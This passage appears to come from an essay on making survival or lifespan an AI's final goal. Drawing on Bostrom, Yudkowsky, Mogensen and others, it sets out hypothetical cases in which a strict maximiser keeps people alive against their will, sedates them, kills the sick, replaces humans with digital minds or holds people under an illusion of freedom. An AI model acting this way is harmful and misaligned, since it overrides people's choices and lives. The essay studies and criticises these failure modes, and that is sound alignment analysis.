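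Which policy gives sapient life the best chance of survival also depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose that one policy carries a 10% risk of extinction over the next century, perhaps because it rushes people into space, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year after that. A more cautious policy carries a 1% risk this century and 1 in 10,000 a year after that. After 1,000 years, the chance that sapient life has survived is 90% under the cautious policy and 89% under the other. After 10,000 years, it is 37% under the cautious policy and 82% under the other.

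Setting the date at infinity, as Akritidis does, makes the choice even harder. If the yearly risk never fell below some fixed level, however small, the chance of surviving forever would be zero under both policies, so the goal would give no reason to prefer either. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark finds a similar problem with any final goal for the universe. A fully defined goal would have to specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and physicists do not know whether time has an end. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that seems both definable and desirable.

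### What a strict maximiser would do

A strict maximiser takes any option that increases its chosen quantity, however small the gain and whatever else is lost. Few people behave like this, but a powerful AI might if its developers gave it a single quantity to increase. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a forum thread, players proposed goals for an AI, and others explained how a superhuman intelligence could satisfy each goal disastrously. One player suggested an AI that wanted only to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. Another replied that it might take control of humanity, make people breed to the brink of starvation and have them ask it very easy questions five times a day.

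An AI that maximised the remaining years of people alive now would forbid most pleasures that carry a risk of death. Suppose a woman who does not age has a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year and takes up climbing, which adds 1 in 10,000. Her life expectancy falls from 1,400 years to about 1,230. The same hobby would shorten the life expectancy of someone who otherwise had exactly 40 years left by only about a month. The longer people could live, the more a strict maximiser would restrict them. But it would also take enormous risks for a large enough gain in years. In Bostrom's simplest model, it would accept a risk of death of up to 97%.

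The AI would also keep people alive against their will. If 1 in 200 unageing people chose to die each year, preventing those deaths would raise life expectancy by 1,225 years. This conclusion requires no extra assumption about human psychology, because a year that someone hates counts as much towards the goal as a year that she loves. Whether the AI would go further and sedate everyone for safety depends on how its developers defined survival. Sedation would be an excellent way to prevent accidents if sedated years counted, but useless if only years of waking thought did.

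Maximising average lifespan would lead to fewer births. In a population that averages 1,000 years, a child who would live for 900 happy years lowers the average, so a strict maximiser would prevent the birth. It would also prefer one person who lived 1,001 years to 100 million who lived 1,000. Both results assume that the average covers only that population. If it included everybody who has ever lived, even a child who would live to 80 would probably raise it, because so many people died in childhood. Mogensen points out that judgements based on average wellbeing likewise depend on people far away or long dead, whom nobody's choice can affect.

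Whether such an AI would kill people also depends on which average its developers chose. Killing a woman of 40 shortens her life, which lowers the average lifespan of everyone who ever lives. But if the average were the life expectancy of only the people alive at a given moment, the AI could raise it by killing the sick.

If the goal were total life-years, the AI would look for the sapient beings that need the fewest resources to sustain. If a digital mind needed a hundredth of the resources of a human, the resources that support 8 billion people could support 800 billion digital minds, and a strict maximiser would replace the people. This result requires more assumptions than the earlier ones. Digital minds would have to be possible, be sapient and need fewer resources than humans, and the resources that support humans would have to be transferable to them. Without those assumptions, the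 goal implies only that it does not matter whose years they are.

A goal that counts years could lead an AI to replace humans. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that maximising total wellbeing without favouring any species could also lead to the recommendation that AIs replace humans. So although adding happiness to the goal would stop an AI from filling the world with miserable people, it would not protect the people who exist now.

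Patel pointed out to Musk that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread, and asked why an AI would find humans the most interesting thing to fill the galaxy with. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees. He also argued that eliminating humanity would free resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity developed. That is a sensible reason for an AI that values variety as well as quantity to keep humanity, but an AI that maximised quantity alone would take the extra robots. Even an AI that valued variety might not protect many people, because it could learn a great deal about humanity from a small reserve. Patel suggested that it could also make a million different kinds of robot.

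The number of lives is perhaps the strangest thing to maximise, since the way to do it is to make lives as short as possible. Mogensen describes Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run by minds copied from human brains, in which copies called spurs would do most of the work. Each spur would last minutes or hours and end after finishing one task. If every spur lasted an hour and counted as a separate sapient being, 100 billion life-years could be divided into about 877 trillion lives. Under critical-level utilitarianism, this world would be a catastrophe, because hardly any spur could reach a positive critical level.

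If the total number of years is limited, a goal that counts lives favours short ones. The example of trillions of spurs also assumes, among other things, that a copy is a new person and not an episode in the life of the person copied. Mogensen regards it as unclear whether this is so. With ordinary human beings, the goal would still favour as many births as possible, even if parents and children could barely feed themselves.

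An AI that maximised the chance of sapient life in the far future would give no weight to how many people survived. If leaving 8 billion people free gave a 90.0% chance that sapient life would exist in a million years, and keeping 10,000 people in guarded shelters while letting everyone else die gave 90.1%, the AI would choose the shelters. Musk's phrase "the probable lifespan of intelligence" also does not require any of the survivors to be human, though his wider goal includes variety and he wants humanity to survive.

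Akritidis extends this reasoning in a thought experiment about AIs that value only the survival of their own kind, "without any consideration for equality, happiness or rights". They build only as many of themselves as they need and recycle any they cannot support. They regard humans as the most immediate threat, and keep them happy and under the illusion of freedom for as long as humans are useful.

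He does not want people to live like this. He argues that indefinite survival requires diversity, and that tyranny makes a society fragile by reducing it. He therefore rejects dictatorship, racism and dogma. The argument may well be right in many cases, but it makes the case for freedom depend on a prediction about survival. If a careful study found that some oppression made extinction less likely, his principle would support that oppression. He already accepts that force and indoctrination can be justified temporarily to combat intolerance.

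### Survival as a means

The best defence of giving survival priority is that almost every other aim depends on it. Nobody can enjoy music, raise a child or discover a law of physics after dying, and if humanity dies out, nobody can do these things again. Akritidis argues that even hedonists, who think that only pleasure matters, should prefer pleasure for ever to pleasure for 80 years, and so need somebody to keep them alive.

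Extinction is also irreversible, whereas people who keep humanity going can still change course if they later decide that this was a mistake. If we are unsure what is worth wanting, this is a strong reason to survive long enough to find out.

These arguments support survival because of what it makes possible. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky offers a useful test for the claim that all morality comes down to one principle. Someone might recommend complexity as the goal for an AI because it would lead mothers to love their daughters, but that person values the love rather than the complexity. If complexity were the true goal, a mother's love would matter only because it was complex, and an AI would replace it with anything more complex.

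Survival fails the same test. Someone who defends it by saying that the dead cannot love their children must also care about love. If survival were the only goal, parents' love would matter only because it kept children alive, and it would lose its value once machines could keep them alive more reliably. Hardly anyone believes this, and Akritidis himself relies on people's love for their families to persuade them to accept his principle.

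Needing something is also different from needing as much of it as possible. A pianist needs to live long enough to play a concert, but she need not give up the piano to avoid the small risk of dying on the way there. Once people have a good chance of surviving, reducing the risk further may take away more of what they live for than it protects.

Irreversibility also has limits as a defence. A dictatorship that lasted until the sun destroyed the Earth would be irreversible even though it would not kill everyone. Mogensen quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent destruction of its potential for a desirable future. Someone worried about irreversible mistakes should want to avoid both, but a strict survival maximiser would accept the dictatorship if it made extinction any less likely.

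Mogensen treats it as an open question whether it would be morally better for humanity to continue. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but billions of people will die even if humanity survives. Anyone who thinks extinction is especially bad therefore has to explain why it matters that others live on after those who die.

One argument for survival is that more happy lives make the world better. On this "total view", a catastrophe that killed everyone would be so bad mostly because it would prevent a vast number of future people from existing. But many people think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen shows that this makes it surprisingly hard to say that survival is good, even when survival brings other benefits.

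| World | Afryea's wellbeing | Beom-seok's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Does not exist |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

World C is the same as A except for an extra happy person, so on this view C is not better than A. But C is better than B, because the same two people exist in both and C has more wellbeing, shared equally. If B were better than A, C would have to be better than A too, which it is not. So B is not better than A, even though Afryea is better off in B and the only other change, the extra person, is supposed to be neutral. That addition has cancelled out her gain, and adding many future people could likewise cancel out whatever else was good about humanity continuing.

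Critics often object that if happy lives are neutral and miserable lives are bad, it would be best to have no more children, since a few of them would be miserable. Mogensen uses the same reasoning to reply that if adding neutral lives can cancel out good things, it can also cancel out bad ones, so extinction need not be better either.

Another answer is that humanity is worth conserving for its own sake. Mogensen describes the philosopher Johann Frick's argument that humanity's intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities are valuable in themselves, which gives us reason to want it to continue. This fits how many people feel, since they want humanity to go on but don't want to fill the planet with as many people as it can hold. However, Mogensen thinks the case is overstated, because it applies only to things that are valuable on the whole, and humanity has also been responsible for genocide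 and the extinction of many other species. A person who wanted to conserve everything valuable might therefore have mixed feelings about humanity.

People who care most about great achievements might even prefer a shorter history. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*. Many comfortable but undistinguished centuries could similarly lower a civilisation's average level of excellence. But a person who lives in one of those centuries may be glad to be alive, which is a good reason not to judge a civilisation by that average.

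Mogensen argues that any minimally plausible moral view must allow that it would be better for humanity to end if a large enough share of future lives would be horrible. This rules out survival as the only goal. A strict maximiser would keep humanity going even if every future life were unbearable, because its goal does not depend on how those lives feel.

A goal that counts only sapient beings also leaves out most animals. Mogensen counts every being whose interests matter, and notes that some philosophers see humanity's treatment of animals as a reason to doubt that human survival is good. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, many in very poor conditions. If raising billions more would make human extinction slightly less likely, a maximiser of human or sapient survival would raise them.

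Survival could instead be a constraint. For example, an AI might reject any plan with more than a 1 in 100,000 risk of causing extinction and use other values to choose among the rest. It would then have no reason to lock people in shelters to reduce the risk further. Someone would still have to choose the limit, decide what to do if every plan exceeded it, and allow exceptions if survival would be worse than extinction. But a constraint fits the best arguments for survival much better than a goal of maximising it does.

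### Goals that leave room for other values

One alternative is to give each person a right to go on living or to stop. An AI would offer treatment to anyone who wanted it, and let people refuse it or give it up later. This would satisfy both the woman who wants to stop at 90 and the man who hopes to see the year 4000. It would also remove the incentive to keep people alive against their will, since the AI would no longer be trying to increase how long they lived.

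People who exercise a right to go on living use resources that others need. Akritidis supports a right to pursue personal immortality, but he combines it with population caps and birth limits, and would offer the treatment only to people willing to pay heavily for it. He rejects state-subsidised treatment without limits on how many children people have, because he considers it unsustainable. The right is worth little to people who cannot afford the treatment. It also does not settle how many people should be born or how much risk of extinction everyone should share, because nobody can opt out of extinction.

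A second approach makes survival one value among several, alongside others such as freedom, happiness, relationships and fairness. Yudkowsky points out in *Fake Utility Functions* that an AI's goal could contain any number of terms, but he warns that leaving out even one human value could be disastrous. An AI that gave people survival, comfort and everything else they wanted except control over their own lives might create a world like the one in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so thoroughly that they can do almost nothing for themselves.

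Listing the values would not be enough, because they conflict. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses the difficulty of pursuing several independent objectives when none can be reduced to another. Ethicists have proved that certain sets of attractive principles for comparing populations cannot all be true. Choosing between 1 billion people living 100 years and 100 million living 1,000, for instance, requires deciding how many lives a longer life is worth. The British respondents' answers seemed to change depending on how long the lives already were, which would be hard to capture with a fixed weight for each value.

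Developers could also avoid specifying values directly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but not get him what he wants.

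The same could be true of long life. A man who says in a survey that he would refuse life-extending treatment because he expects 50 years of frailty might accept it if he knew he would stay healthy. An AI that understood this would not treat his survey answer as final. But the diamond is an easy case, since Fred needs only one fact to change his mind. What the man would want after living for 500 years might depend on whom he had loved, what he had lost and whether he had grown bored.

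Yudkowsky describes three problems in working out someone's wishes, and a very long life might involve all of them. The wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls *spread*. They may contradict each other (*muddle*), as when someone does not want to live for ever but never wants to die tomorrow. They may also be so distant from the person (*distance*) that she would not understand them even after a long explanation.

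Yudkowsky does not want to combine everyone's wishes by simple majority vote. He suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. This could protect a minority who badly wanted to live for centuries or to stop living. But somebody has to decide how to measure the strength of a wish, and different measures would favour different people. The proposal also starts from human wishes, so animals and digital minds would matter only as much as people turned out to care about them.

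Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should need less agreement among people to forbid a narrow range of outcomes than to steer humanity towards one. It should leave people's options open where their future choices are unpredictable, and stop safely instead of guessing if human wishes prove too chaotic to work out. People would probably agree much more readily that they do not want everyone to die than on how long everyone should live, so such an AI might prevent extinction and leave each person to choose a lifespan.

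Even so, the AI would have to decide what to do about a woman of 90 who refuses treatment if it predicted that she would be very glad to be alive at 300. Yudkowsky says that a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because people are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too ready to interfere. He thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI, which might predict far better. He would let people's wiser future selves warn them against choices they would regret, but would demand much more certainty before letting those selves push them into something new. The woman's case fits both descriptions, because her death would be an irreversible loss that the AI expected her to regret, while keeping her alive would force on her two centuries she had said she did not want.
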